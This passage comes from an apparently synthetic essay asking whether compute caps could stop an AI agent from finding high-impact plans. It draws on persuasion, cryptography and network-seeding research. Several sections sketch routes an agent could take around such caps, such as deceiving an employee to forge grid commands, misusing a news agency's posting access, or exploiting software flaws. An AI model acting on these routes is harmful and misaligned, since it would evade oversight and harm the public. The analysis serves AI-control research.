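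The translation also sets the threshold at 100 per cent, and Grastien shows that this case is easy. To make the receiver certain, the sender has to rule out every scenario in which the claim is false. Facts only rule scenarios out, so disclosing an extra fact can't prevent certainty. The sender can therefore disclose every fact and check whether any scenario remains in which the claim is false.

For lower thresholds, Grastien gives a new proof that the problem is NP-hard. The proof turns each set in the exact-cover problem into a fact the sender can disclose. Disclosing a fact rules out one heavily weighted scenario against the claim for each element of the set, but also some lightly weighted scenarios in favour. The sender has to cover every element to rule out all the heavy scenarios. Covering an element twice rules out an extra light scenario, which leaves the belief just short of the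 threshold.

The margins in this construction are very small. For the three overlapping sets, the threshold is 51.7 per cent, and the best selection reaches 51.2 per cent. With a hundred elements, the threshold is always below 50.13 per cent, while a sender who discloses everything reaches exactly 50 per cent. The proof therefore shows that the last fraction of a percentage point can be hard to gain, but not that a large change in belief is hard to achieve, which a bound on high-impact persuasion would require.

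Wojtowicz also mentions easy cases. For example, if the facts are separate measurements and the claim is that their average is high, the sender only has to disclose the highest ones.

### AI systems against expert persuaders

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

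*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment, gives some idea of how such systems persuade people. It tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing the instructions made them up to 27 per cent more so. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims and also tended to be less accurate.

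This is consistent with Grastien's theorem because the models were solving a different problem. In his problem, the sender has a fixed list of true facts and chooses among them only once. A chatbot can add facts, respond to each objection as it comes up, and say false things. It also only needs to persuade more people than a canvasser would, not find the best possible message.

These conversations take little computation after the model's training. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about $10^{15}$ operations to produce 5,000 words or parts of words, so a cap on computation per output that is low enough to prevent a persuasive conversation would also prevent almost any other conversation of that length.

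### Problems made hard on purpose

Cryptography needs average-case hardness, because a scheme is useless if it protects only the users whose keys happen to produce the hardest problems. Designers can aim for this because the keyholder creates the problem, starting with a secret answer, building a problem around it and publishing the problem.

An early attempt to base encryption on a hard problem, proposed by Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman in 1978, used subset sum. The keyholder starts with a list such as 2, 3, 7, 14, 30, in which each number is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones. Subset sum is easy for such a list, because repeatedly taking the largest number that still fits always works. The keyholder then disguises the list by multiplying each number by a secret number, here 17, and keeping the remainder after division by another secret number, here 61. This gives 34, 51, 58,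 55, 22. To send the message 10101, someone adds the first, third and fifth numbers of the disguised list and sends the total, 114. The keyholder multiplies this by 18, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and gets a remainder of 39 after division by 61. The only numbers in the original list that add up to 39 are the first, third and fifth (2, 7 and 30), so the message is 10101.

To read the message, an eavesdropper who sees 114 and the public list must solve a subset-sum problem. Subset sum is NP-hard, but the lists that Merkle and Hellman's method produces have a special structure, which the keyholder uses to decrypt messages. In 1982 Adi Shamir found a polynomial-time method of using that structure to decrypt them without the key.

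Newer schemes hide the answer with noise. In a small example, the secret is two numbers, *a* = 23 and *b* = 58, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 97. The keyholder computes 14*a* + 71*b* = 75 and 52*a* + 9*b* = 69, then changes each result by one and publishes 76 and 68. Solving the published equations with school algebra gives *a* = 56 and *b* = 72, which is far from the secret pair. Further equations would determine the right pair, but each would have its own error. A guess is easy to check, because the right pair fits every equation to within one.

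With two unknowns, a computer can try all 9,409 pairs. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on encryption keys. Its smallest version has 512 unknowns and more than $10^{432}$ possible secrets. Mathematicians call this problem *learning with errors*. It is closely related to finding particular points in a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions, so cryptography based on it is called lattice cryptography.

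Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. Such a proof would also establish P ≠ NP, because a checker can recognise the secret quickly. Proving P ≠ NP would not be enough, however. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described a possible world, Heuristica, in which P ≠ NP but nobody can produce instances that are hard on average. Oded Regev proved in 2005 that an efficient method for solving random learning-with-errors problems would yield an efficient quantum method for the hardest instances of certain lattice problems. The random problems can therefore be easy only if those lattice instances are easy for a quantum computer, which nobody has ruled out.

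The main evidence that the problems behind cryptography are hard is that many capable people have tried to solve them and failed. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), says this is the best time for AI to get good at breaking cryptographic schemes, because governments and companies are choosing new ones now. He adds that this would not hold if AI undermined all the hard problems at once.

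### Attacks that leave the hard problem unsolved

Attackers seldom solve the mathematical problem that a cryptographic scheme relies on. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) compares their methods with guessing the code of a gate whose keypad has four worn keys. If the code uses each of those digits once, there are 24 possibilities instead of 10,000. Computers leave similar traces. One simple program for producing digital signatures does an extra multiplication for every 1 in the secret key, so its running time reveals something about the key. Cloudflare notes that attackers have used AI to analyse such traces for over a decade.

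Keyholders can also fail to create a hard problem. An RSA key, the older type that still protects much of the internet, contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and factoring the product is hard if the primes are large and random. In 2012 Nadia Heninger and colleagues collected millions of public keys and found that some devices had generated their primes with too little randomness, so that different keys shared a prime. Finding a shared factor takes very little computation. For example, 77 and 91 share the factor 7, and dividing by it gives 77 = 7 × 11 and 91 = 7 × 13. The researchers needed no better way of factoring to obtain the private keys of 0.5 per cent of the web servers and similar machines they surveyed.

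Attackers can also exploit mistakes in the software. *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (2026) examines failures in programs that implement ML-DSA, NIST's lattice-based standard for digital signatures, and discusses also signing each message with an older method to limit the damage from a single bug. An expert quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* says attackers target the implementation even when the cryptography itself is bad.

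### Anthropic's lattice algorithm

AI systems have recently begun to find faster attacks on problems that cryptography relies on being hard. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. The company's model found a symmetry that earlier researchers had not exploited, and using it halves the effective key size. An attack that would have taken $2^{128}$ steps takes $2^{64}$, the same kind of saving that meet in the middle gives for subset sum. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Green treats HAWK as a proposal rather than a scheme in use, and the attack still takes exponential time.

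On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four more papers, reporting results that unreleased Claude models had found. The main result is an algorithm for quantum computers, machines that exploit quantum physics to solve certain problems faster than ordinary computers can. It applies to *structured* lattices. In an unstructured scheme, a block of 256 equations in 256 unknowns needs 65,536 separate random numbers. ML-KEM and ML-DSA derive the whole block from 256 random numbers. This structure keeps their keys small, but it may also help an attacker. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) reports that even with this saving, ML-KEM's middle version exchanges 2,272 bytes to set up a key, against 64 for a modern scheme based on elliptic curves.

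Anthropic's own statement, which Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026) and The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) report, is careful about the scope of the result. So is the assessment by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, which IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* summarises. Together they give this picture:

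| Target | Effect of the new results |
|---|---|
| Some structured-lattice problems, at sizes far above those in use | A quantum computer could solve them faster than by any earlier method |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA at their standard sizes | No practical effect; the new method is much slower than existing attacks |
| Structured lattices attacked with ordinary computers | No new attack |
| Unstructured lattices | No new attack; the other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in them |

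The existing attacks on the two standards are impractical, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The review group estimates that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) instead gives $2^{1000}$ as a number of quantum bits, which would require more atoms than the observable universe contains.

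The new algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than polynomial time but much more slowly than exponential time. For illustration, suppose a quasi-polynomial method takes $2^{(\log_2 n)^4}$ steps (this is not Anthropic's formula) and an exponential one takes $2^n$. At *n* = 256, the quasi-polynomial method takes $2^{4096}$ steps and the exponential one takes $2^{256}$. They take the same number of steps at *n* = 65,536, and the quasi-polynomial method is faster for larger *n*.

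Designers can ordinarily respond to a better attack by making the problem larger. The result weakens this defence only if they do so by increasing the size of each block. According to IT-Administrator, the schemes' quantum security would then grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the block size at 256 and add more blocks instead.

Anthropic says the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices, though it still considers the two standards among the strongest public-key algorithms available. The review group expects improvements soon. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the group sees the key question as whether those improvements could ever make the actual standards easier to break. Researchers have also used OpenAI's refutation of the exponential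 time hypothesis to build slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices, and these attacks need no quantum computer. The review group recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break all of them, and designing systems in which one scheme can quickly replace another.

### Choosing the problem and closing the other routes

Computational hardness is a stronger barrier in cryptography than in elections or persuasion because a keyholder can choose a problem from a family that has resisted attack, make it as large as necessary and replace it if someone finds a weakness. An election manipulator's problem depends on the voters' preferences and a persuader's depends on the audience's beliefs, and nobody chooses these to make the problem hard. Even in cryptography, the barrier fails if an attacker can avoid solving the problem, for example by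 exploiting a timing leak or a bug.

High-impact plans mostly resemble elections and persuasion in this respect, because nobody designed economies or public opinion so that finding a way to disrupt them would be a hard problem. The agent also has more choice than a codebreaker, who usually needs one particular key. Any plan above the threshold will do, much as any weak key would do for Heninger and colleagues.

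Cryptography can make some routes to a large effect computationally hard. If the controllers of a power grid accept only signed commands, an agent must forge a signature to send a false one. But a compute cap adds little protection. Suppose forging a signature means finding one of $2^{128}$ keys, and testing a key takes a single operation. An agent capped at $10^{26}$ operations would have about a 3 in 10 trillion chance of succeeding. With ten thousand times as much computation, its chance would still be only about 3 in a billion. The agent would do better to look for a flaw in the controllers' software or an employee it can deceive, and a cap matters only if those searches also take a lot of computation.

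## Finding influential points in networks

A leverage point is a place in a system where a small intervention has a large effect. For most systems, including economies and public opinion, nobody has defined leverage precisely enough to prove how hard it is to find, but networks are an exception. When a message spreads from person to person, the leverage points are the people who would spread it furthest. Theorists have worked out how hard it is to find the best of them and how well simple rules find them.

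### Choosing whom to tell first

A network consists of nodes, such as people, and edges, the links between them. *Influence maximisation* is the problem of choosing *k* people, called seeds, to receive a message first so that it reaches as many others as possible. Pedro Domingos and Matthew Richardson posed it for marketing, where a company might give free samples to a few customers and hope they recommend the product.

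*Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) analysed the problem for several models of how messages spread. In the *independent cascade* model, everyone who hears the message gets one chance to pass it on to each contact, and each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability. The spread stops when nobody new hears the message.

Finding the best seeds in this model is NP-hard, because it includes as a special case set cover, the problem of deciding whether some *k* sets in a collection together contain every element. Each set and each element is represented by a person, and the person for a set always passes the message to the people for its elements. Trying every choice is infeasible even for a modest network, since there are about $3 \times 10^{88}$ ways to pick 30 seeds from 10,748 people.

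However, a simple "greedy" rule does well. It starts with no seeds and repeatedly adds the person who would increase the expected reach most, without ever reversing a choice. Kempe and colleagues proved that the expected reach of the *k* seeds it picks is at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63 per cent) of that of the best *k* seeds.

### Diminishing returns

Suppose a village has twelve households and the sender can tell two of three people, who each pass the message to the households they know:

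| Person | Households they know | Gain if chosen first | Gain after Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 to 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Ben | 7 to 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cara | 3 to 10 | 8 | – |

The greedy rule picks Cara first, then either Ann or Ben, and reaches ten households. Ann and Ben together would have reached all twelve, so the rule gets 83 per cent of the best result.

Ann adds six households if she comes first but only two after Cara, because Cara has already reached the other four. Nobody in the village ever adds more households by coming later. A function with this property is *submodular*. In symbols, if *f*(*S*) is the reach of a set of seeds *S*, and *T* contains all of *S* and perhaps more, then for any further person *v*

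$$f(S \cup \{v\}) - f(S) \ge f(T \cup \{v\}) - f(T).$$

The 63 per cent guarantee follows from this property. Suppose the best *k* seeds reach *R* people and the greedy rule has reached *G* so far. Adding all of the best seeds to the current ones would bring the total to at least *R*, so together they would add at least *R* − *G*. Their separate gains sum to at least as much, since none of them gains by coming after the others, and at least one of them must therefore add (*R* − *G*)/*k* or more. The greedy rule picks the largest gain available, so each step closes at least 1/*k* of the gap. After *k* steps the gap is at most

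$$\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^k R,$$

which is always less than *R*/*e*. With two seeds the formula leaves a gap of at most a quarter, so the rule reaches at least 75 per cent of the best possible.

In the independent cascade model, reach depends on chance, but Kempe and colleagues reduced it to the village example. They treated the coin for every possible attempt as if it were tossed before the message starts to spread. Once the results are known, each seed reaches a fixed set of people, and the reach of several seeds is the number of people in at least one of their sets. That number has diminishing returns for every possible outcome of the tosses, so its average does too.

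No efficient method can guarantee a larger share in every case unless P = NP. *Limitations of Greed* (2020) explains that this follows from Uriel Feige's theorem about covering problems. The proven difficulty begins only above a certain share of the optimum, as it does in 3-SAT when more than 87.5 per cent of the conditions must be satisfied. An agent whose threshold is half of the best possible reach can always meet it with the greedy rule.

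An agent can also make up for a poor choice of seeds by using more of them. By the same calculation, 2*k* seeds chosen greedily reach at least 86 per cent of what the best *k* would, and 3*k* reach at least 95 per cent.

### How much computation the greedy rule takes

The greedy rule requires estimating how far a message would spread from each candidate set of seeds. *A Survey on Influence Maximization* (2022) reports that calculating this exactly is #P-hard. #P is a class of counting problems, such as counting how many settings of the variables satisfy a logical formula, and its hardest problems are at least as hard as any in NP. As with plans that depend on chance, simulation can provide an estimate instead. Kempe and colleagues simulated 10,000 cascades for each set of seeds and found the results about as good as with 300,000. Using estimates lowers the 63 per cent guarantee slightly,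 but running more simulations makes the reduction smaller.

Their test network linked 10,748 physicists who had written papers together, with about 53,000 pairs of co-authors. In one of their models, the *linear threshold* model, people adopt an idea once the share of their contacts who have adopted it reaches a threshold set at random for each person. In this model, the greedy rule reached about 18 per cent more people than choosing the physicists with the most co-authors, and over 40 per cent more than choosing those with the shortest average distance to everyone else. Both simpler rules picked people who were close to one another, so their audiences largely overlapped. Still, choosing by number of co-authors reached about 85 per cent as many people as the greedy rule.

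Choosing 30 seeds this way means considering up to 10,748 people at each of 30 steps, with 10,000 simulations for each person and at most 106,000 coin tosses per simulation. The total is about $3.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations, roughly what a language model with 100 billion parameters uses to write 1,700 words. A later version of the rule skips most of the estimates, because a person who added little at an earlier step cannot add more later. *A Survey on Influence Maximization in a Social Network* (2018) reports that this version runs up to 700 times faster. At that speed, the search would take about as much computation as writing two or three words, so any limit on a language model's output strict enough to prevent it would make the model useless.

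Getting a map of the network is much harder than doing the computation. The physicists' map came from published papers, but few groups keep such a record. Sadler (2025), in *Seeding a Simple Contagion*, proposes a method that needs much less data. It sorts people into broad categories, fits a random network to the links between the categories, and calculates how many people a seed from each category would reach on average. The sender then picks seeds from the category with the highest average. The computation grows with the number of categories, so the method needs even less of it than the greedy rule does.

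### Steering a whole network

Engineers have a more demanding definition of influence over a network. A system is *controllable* from a set of nodes if outside signals to them can drive it from any initial state to any desired state in finite time, as Pósfai, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of correlations on network controllability*, put it. The standard model is linear. The state of node *i* changes at a rate

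$$\dot{x}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}x_j + u_i,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the strength of the link from node *j* to node *i*, and $u_i$ is the outside signal, if there is one.

In *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási studied how many nodes need their own signal to control the whole network. They call these driver nodes. Trying every set of nodes in a network of one hundred would take about $10^{30}$ tests. Their method takes polynomial time and is fast even for a million nodes. It finds a *maximum matching*, the largest possible set of links in which no two start at the same node or end at the same node. Every node that no link in this set points to is a driver node.

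In a chain where A feeds B, B feeds C and C feeds D, all three links can be in the matching. Only A has no matched link pointing to it, so one signal controls the whole chain. If A instead feeds B, C and D directly, the matching can contain only one of the three links, and the network needs three signals. B, C and D all respond to the same input, so a signal to A cannot move them independently. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) notes that the matching gives the right number of signals for almost all link strengths.

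A slight change makes the problem NP-hard. Olshevsky (2013), in *Minimal Controllability Problems*, takes the strengths of the links as given and asks for the smallest number of nodes that the signals have to touch. Liu, Slotine and Barabási instead count separate signals, each of which may feed several nodes. A linear system has certain basic patterns of movement, and if each pattern grows or decays at a different rate, the chosen nodes must include at least one from every pattern. For example, if three of the patterns involve nodes 1 and 2, nodes 2 and 3, and nodes 1 and 3, no single node is in all three, but any two of these nodes are enough. With many patterns, finding the smallest such set is NP-hard.

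Even approximating the smallest number of nodes needed to control a system of *n* nodes to within a factor of *c* log *n* is NP-hard, for some constant *c*. A greedy rule that keeps adding the most useful node achieves such a factor with a somewhat larger constant. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey, still presents these as the two main results. Olshevsky argues that the greedy rule is often good enough, since an engineer with a very large system mainly wants to avoid acting on most of its nodes. In his simulations of random networks, the rule never needed more than two nodes.

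In the linear model, doubling a signal always doubles its effect, but a real power line trips at a certain load, and a real crowd may panic suddenly. The definition also ignores how strong the signals have to be. *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks* (Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues, 2015) found that the energy needed to push a network in different directions depends strongly on the number of driver nodes. A network that can in theory be controlled through a few nodes may therefore be impossible to steer through them in practice.

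The definition is also too strict for an agent that only wants a large effect. Liu, Slotine and Barabási found that driver nodes tend not to be the ones with the most links. In the example where A feeds B, C and D, a signal to A alone cannot control the network, but it moves all four nodes. The agent can look for nodes like A, which takes little more than counting links.

### A few more seeds at random

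An agent may not need to look for well-connected people. In *Just a Few Seeds More*, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025) compared optimal seeding with random seeding in the independent cascade model. Across a broad range of random networks, they found that either random seeding with a few more seeds spreads the message further than optimal seeding, or even optimal seeding does not spread it far. Simulations on real networks gave similar results. In an example from *Are Influencers Overrated?*, a 2018 Stanford GSB article on an earlier draft, seven random seeds may reach roughly as many people as five optimal ones.

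A message that spreads easily will usually reach the well-connected centre of the network wherever it starts. Suppose a message from a random seed reaches the centre 30 per cent of the time and then spreads to nearly everyone it can reach. The formula for independent tries then gives five random seeds an 83 per cent chance of success, seven a 92 per cent chance and ten a 97 per cent chance. No choice of seeds could do much better than ten random ones. Random seeds succeed so often that premise 1 of the hardness argument, that high-impact plans are rare, does not hold here.

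In the physicists' network, when each co-author passed on the message with a probability of 10 per cent, one well-chosen seed reached almost a quarter of the network and further seeds added little. With more than twelve seeds, choosing them at random reached more people than choosing the best-connected people. At 1 per cent, each seed reached only about three others on average, so even good seeds had little effect.

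The number of random seeds needed also grows slowly with the size of the network. *Seeding an Uncertain Technology* (Gao, 2025) considers a start-up that knows nothing about the network and is unsure whether its product is good. The best number of seeds grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so it is only about 50% higher for a network of a billion people than for a network of a million.

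Someone without a map of the network can still do better than random choice by asking people about their contacts. One method picks people at random and then seeds a random contact of each. If one person knows ten others who know nobody else, picking a person at random has a one in eleven chance of finding the well-connected person, while picking a random contact of that random person has a ten in eleven chance.

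### Asking villagers who spreads news

Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2019), in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, tested the even simpler method of asking villagers which people would be good at spreading news. Their first experiment covered 213 villages in Karnataka, India, with about 200 households each. In each village, the researchers told three or five households that anyone who called a toll-free number would win cash or a mobile phone. The prizes did not depend on how many people called, so nobody had a reason to keep the news secret.

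The researchers picked these households at random in a third of the villages. In another third they picked respected elders, and in the rest they picked people whom other villagers had named as good at spreading information. Villages averaged 8.1 calls with random households, 6.9 with elders and 11.7 with the people villagers had named. The last group brought in 44 per cent more calls than random households, though 11.7 calls is still few for 200 households.

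The second experiment involved vaccination in 521 villages in the state of Haryana. In some of them, researchers asked 17 random households to name good spreaders of information, recruited the six people with the most nominations, and reminded them throughout the year to tell others about monthly vaccination camps. An average of 23 children came to each camp in these villages, compared with 18.11 in villages with random seeds. That is 27 per cent more, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 22 per cent. When researchers asked for people whom villagers trusted, the results were in between.

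Banerjee and colleagues also suggest how villagers can know this without knowing who talks to whom. In their model, news passes from neighbour to neighbour along with the name of the person it came from. Someone who just counts how often each name comes up will eventually rank everyone correctly by how widely their news travels. If they are right, villagers have already done the search through ordinary conversation, and an agent only has to ask them for the result. In an earlier version of the paper, they caution that the method may not work as well in networks of hundreds of thousands or millions of people.

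These experiments are evidence against the claim that adding a few random seeds works as well as choosing seeds carefully. In Karnataka, the number of calls did not differ significantly between villages with three seeds and villages with five, but choosing better seeds made a clear difference. Banerjee and colleagues say that random seeding works as well only if the message has unlimited time to spread, a single contact is enough to pass it on, and there are many seeds. They consider none of these conditions plausible in their villages. The size of the advantage is less certain, because field experiments of this kind have given relatively imprecise estimates, according to *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks*.

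### Contagions that need several contacts

One friend is enough to pass on news of a prize, but people may want to hear from several before they take a risk. Researchers call this *complex contagion*, as opposed to simple contagion, where one contact is enough. Random seeds are much less effective for it. Suppose a village has 200 people, each with ten contacts chosen at random. The table shows how many people, on average, would have a direct contact among the seeds:

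| Random seeds | People with at least one seed among their contacts | People with at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 37 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 66 | 10 |

When the number of seeds doubles, the middle column slightly less than doubles, which shows diminishing returns. The last column grows four- or fivefold each time because each new seed makes the earlier ones more useful. If a greedy rule counts only people who would adopt, every possible first seed may add nobody, so the rule provides no basis for choosing among them.

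Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, studied how pit planting, a farming technique that can raise maize yields in dry areas, spread in 200 villages in Malawi. They mapped who knew whom, and government staff trained two farmers in each village. In a quarter of the villages, the staff chose the two as they normally would. In the others, the researchers chose them by simulation, using models in which farmers needed either one informed contact or two. The two-contact model usually selected two very central farmers, while the one-contact model selected a central farmer and a more remote one. A cheaper version of the two-contact model used only the locations of people's houses.

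Over three years, adoption rose from zero to about 11 per cent in villages with two central seeds. It was 3 percentage points lower where government staff had chosen the seeds, a difference that was statistically significant in the second year but not in the third. The villages differed more in whether the technique spread at all. In 45 per cent of the villages where staff had chosen the seeds, no farmer other than the trained ones had adopted it after three years. The chance that another farmer adopted it was 56 per cent higher in villages with two central seeds.

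Farmers who knew both trained farmers were also more likely to learn about pit planting and adopt it than farmers who knew only one, as complex contagion predicts. Beaman and colleagues add that this effect is hard to distinguish from other reasons why several central seeds might help. Mapping the villages was expensive, and choosing seeds by the locations of houses instead gave only some of the benefit. But their simulations suggest that a few interviews would be enough to find good seeds. A simple rule other than picking people at random may therefore still work for complex contagion.

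### When every piece has to be in place

Kempe and colleagues also proved that when effects do not have diminishing returns, every efficient method can fail badly. In their proof, the seeds influence a group of intermediaries, and a much larger crowd acts only if every intermediary has acted. Suppose there are ten seeds, 100 intermediaries and a crowd of a million. A choice of seeds that reaches all the intermediaries brings in 1,000,110 people, while one that reaches 99 of them brings in 109.

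For such problems on a network of *n* nodes, it is NP-hard to guarantee a result within a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the best, for any *ε* above zero. With a million nodes and an *ε* of 0.01, this factor is about 870,000, which is close to the ratio between reaching everybody and reaching one person. The same kind of result holds if everyone acts once half of their contacts have. It does not apply to the linear threshold model, because the thresholds there are random and averaging over them smooths out the sudden jumps.

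This theorem is stronger support than the results on planning for premise 3, that no method finds high-impact plans with little computation. The planning results mostly showed that the best plan is hard to find, while this theorem shows that any plan much better than a failure is hard to find. Lowering the threshold from a million people to a thousand therefore does not help the agent. But the theorem is about the worst case. For some random networks made up of communities, theorists have proved that the best strategy for complex contagion is to put all the seeds in a single community, and that strategy takes little computation to work out.

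An agent can also get around the difficulty by using more seeds. In the example, it can ignore the crowd and use the greedy rule to reach as many intermediaries as possible, a goal that does have diminishing returns. If ten perfectly chosen seeds could reach all 100 intermediaries, the greedy rule needs at most 44 seeds. But the agent must know that the intermediaries matter and be able to count how many it has reached.

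If the agent has no such feedback and no spare seeds, the difficulty depends on how many items have to be right together. There are 161,700 ways to choose three items from a hundred, so a computer can try them all. For ten items there are about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ ways. If each check takes a thousand operations, trying them all takes about as much computation as a 100-billion-parameter model uses to write 87,000 words, the length of a novel. For twenty items, the search would take as much computation as writing 2.7 trillion words. A cap on computation could prevent that search while still letting the model write a novel, but only if the agent has to get all twenty items right at once.

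## Leverage in economies, institutions and technology

Theorists have exact models of how a message spreads through a network, so they were able to prove that a greedy choice of whom to tell reaches most of the people that the best choice would reach. Nobody has such a model of an economy, a government or the future of technology. Evidence about how hard it is to find leverage in these systems comes from people who have studied them, from measurements of what past interventions achieved, and from the effort inventors spend on each advance.

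### Meadows's twelve places to intervene

Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist who had worked on computer models of the world economy, published an essay called *Leverage Points* in 1999. It lists twelve kinds of place to intervene in a system, ordered by how much a change there can alter the system's behaviour. Later researchers sorted the twelve into four groups. Dorninger, Abson and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage points for sustainability transformation*, used the groups to classify the interventions in 301 studies of food and energy systems. The table starts with the weakest group, and the examples concern household electricity use:

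| Group | Places to intervene | Example | Share of interventions studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Taxes and standards, the size of reserves, physical layout | The price of electricity | 41% |
| Feedbacks | Delays, and loops that dampen or amplify change | How soon a bill follows use | 17% |
| Design | Access to information, rules, the power to change the system | Where the meter hangs | 37% |
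| Intent | Goals, and the beliefs behind them | Whether the supplier aims to sell more power | 5% |

Meadows illustrates the power of information with a story about identical houses near Amsterdam. Some had the electricity meter in the basement and others had it in the front hall, where residents saw it every day. The houses with the meter in the hall used 30 per cent less electricity.

Meadows calls her ordering tentative, and the evidence for it is mostly stories like this one. Dorninger and colleagues measured where researchers look for interventions, not how much the interventions changed, so their review does not test her ordering. It does suggest that she exaggerated when she guessed that 99 per cent of attention goes to parameters. A test would use the same measure to compare the effects of interventions from several groups in similar systems.

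Even if the ordering is right, and changing a rule usually achieves more than changing a tax rate, an agent still has most of the search left to do. A country has many thousands of rules, and the agent has to find one that matters.

### Finding the lever, choosing a direction and being able to push

Meadows credits Jay Forrester, the engineer who founded the study of such models at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with observing that people who know a system well often know where its leverage points are but push them the wrong way. But Forrester's own *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971) argues that most policy changes have little effect on a social system, that the few sensitive points are not where most people expect, and that people who do find one will probably push it in the wrong direction. In his computer model, for example, building more low-income housing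 made a declining city worse, even for people on low incomes. Critics objected that the model left out the suburbs.

A fishery shows how people can know the lever and still get the direction wrong. Suppose a lake can support at most 1,000 tonnes of fish, and a stock of *S* tonnes grows by 0.4*S*(1 − *S*/1000) tonnes a year. The fleet catches 30 per cent of the stock each year, which keeps the stock steady at 250 tonnes and the catch at 75. Everyone can see that the size of the fleet matters. The table shows the annual catch in tonnes if the fleet changes:

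| Share of the stock caught | First year | Fifth year | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35%, with more boats | 88 | 73 | 44 |
| 30%, with no change | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 20%, with fewer boats | 50 | 69 | 100 |

Five years after the change, the larger fleet still catches more than the smaller one, so anyone comparing the two by trial has to wait at least six years to see that fewer boats are better. A computer with the growth formula can work this out in about a thousand operations. The obstacle to finding the better fleet size is ignorance of how the lake works, which a compute cap hardly affects.

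An agent that wants a large effect of any kind also doesn't need to know the right direction, because it can push either way. If Forrester is right, well-meaning officials have had large effects by mistakenly pushing in the wrong direction.

Having the power to make a change is a separate difficulty from finding the right one. In the studies that Dorninger and colleagues reviewed, policy makers were the main people who would have to carry out 44 per cent of the interventions. A scientist who has found the right law to change still can't change it without votes, money or an official position. Finding what to change and choosing which direction to change it in are search problems, and a compute cap can make them harder. But the cap doesn't take away an official position that an agent or its operator already holds.

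### Levers that everyone knows

Some levers need no search because they help with almost any goal. Money buys labour and equipment, public office gives authority over rules and budgets, credentials make others listen, and publicity reaches many people at once. AI safety researchers use the term *instrumental convergence* for the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same few means.

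Matching these levers to targets takes little computation. Ten levers and a hundred target organisations give a thousand combinations. A language model with 100 billion parameters could write a 500-word assessment of each with about $10^{17}$ operations, as much as it would need to write six novels.

An agent can also copy what has worked before. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a twelve-word message that falsely reported explosions at the White House. Within minutes, the companies in the S&P 500 share index lost about $136 billion in value, though prices recovered almost as quickly. Writing the message took no special skill. The hard part was getting into a trusted account, and an agent whose job is to post for a news agency would already have that access.

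A successful attack becomes harder to copy because people respond to it. Twitter introduced a second login check a month after one such attack, and traders learned to be more suspicious of a single message. Well-known ways to have a large impact also attract competition, so knowing that a billion dollars would help, for example, is not enough to get it.

### Heavy-tailed effects and crude screening

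An agent with some money or authority still has to choose how to use it. The choice is easier if effects are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few options account for much of the total. The agent then gains a great deal from even a rough method of selection.

The best-known data come from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a report published in 2006 that estimated the cost and effect of 107 health interventions, from surgery to free condoms. It measures effects in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), where one DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) gives these figures:

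| Interventions | DALYs prevented per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Median | 5 |
| Mean of all 107 | 23 |
| Mean of the best quarter | 79 |
| Mean of the best 2.5 per cent | 250 |

An agent that picks at random prevents 23 DALYs per $1,000 on average. If it can tell only whether an intervention is in the best quarter, and picks at random from that quarter, the average rises to 79. It doesn't have to examine the whole list, since ten interventions drawn at random include at least one from the best quarter about 94 per cent of the time. Picking from the best 2.5 per cent, about three interventions, prevents as many DALYs as choosing at random with eleven times the money.

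80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, found a similar pattern in most of the other large datasets it examined, which covered health, education, social policy and climate change. The best 2.5 per cent of interventions were usually 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the mean. An intervention's cost was only weakly related to its effect, so an agent can't identify the most effective ones by their cost.

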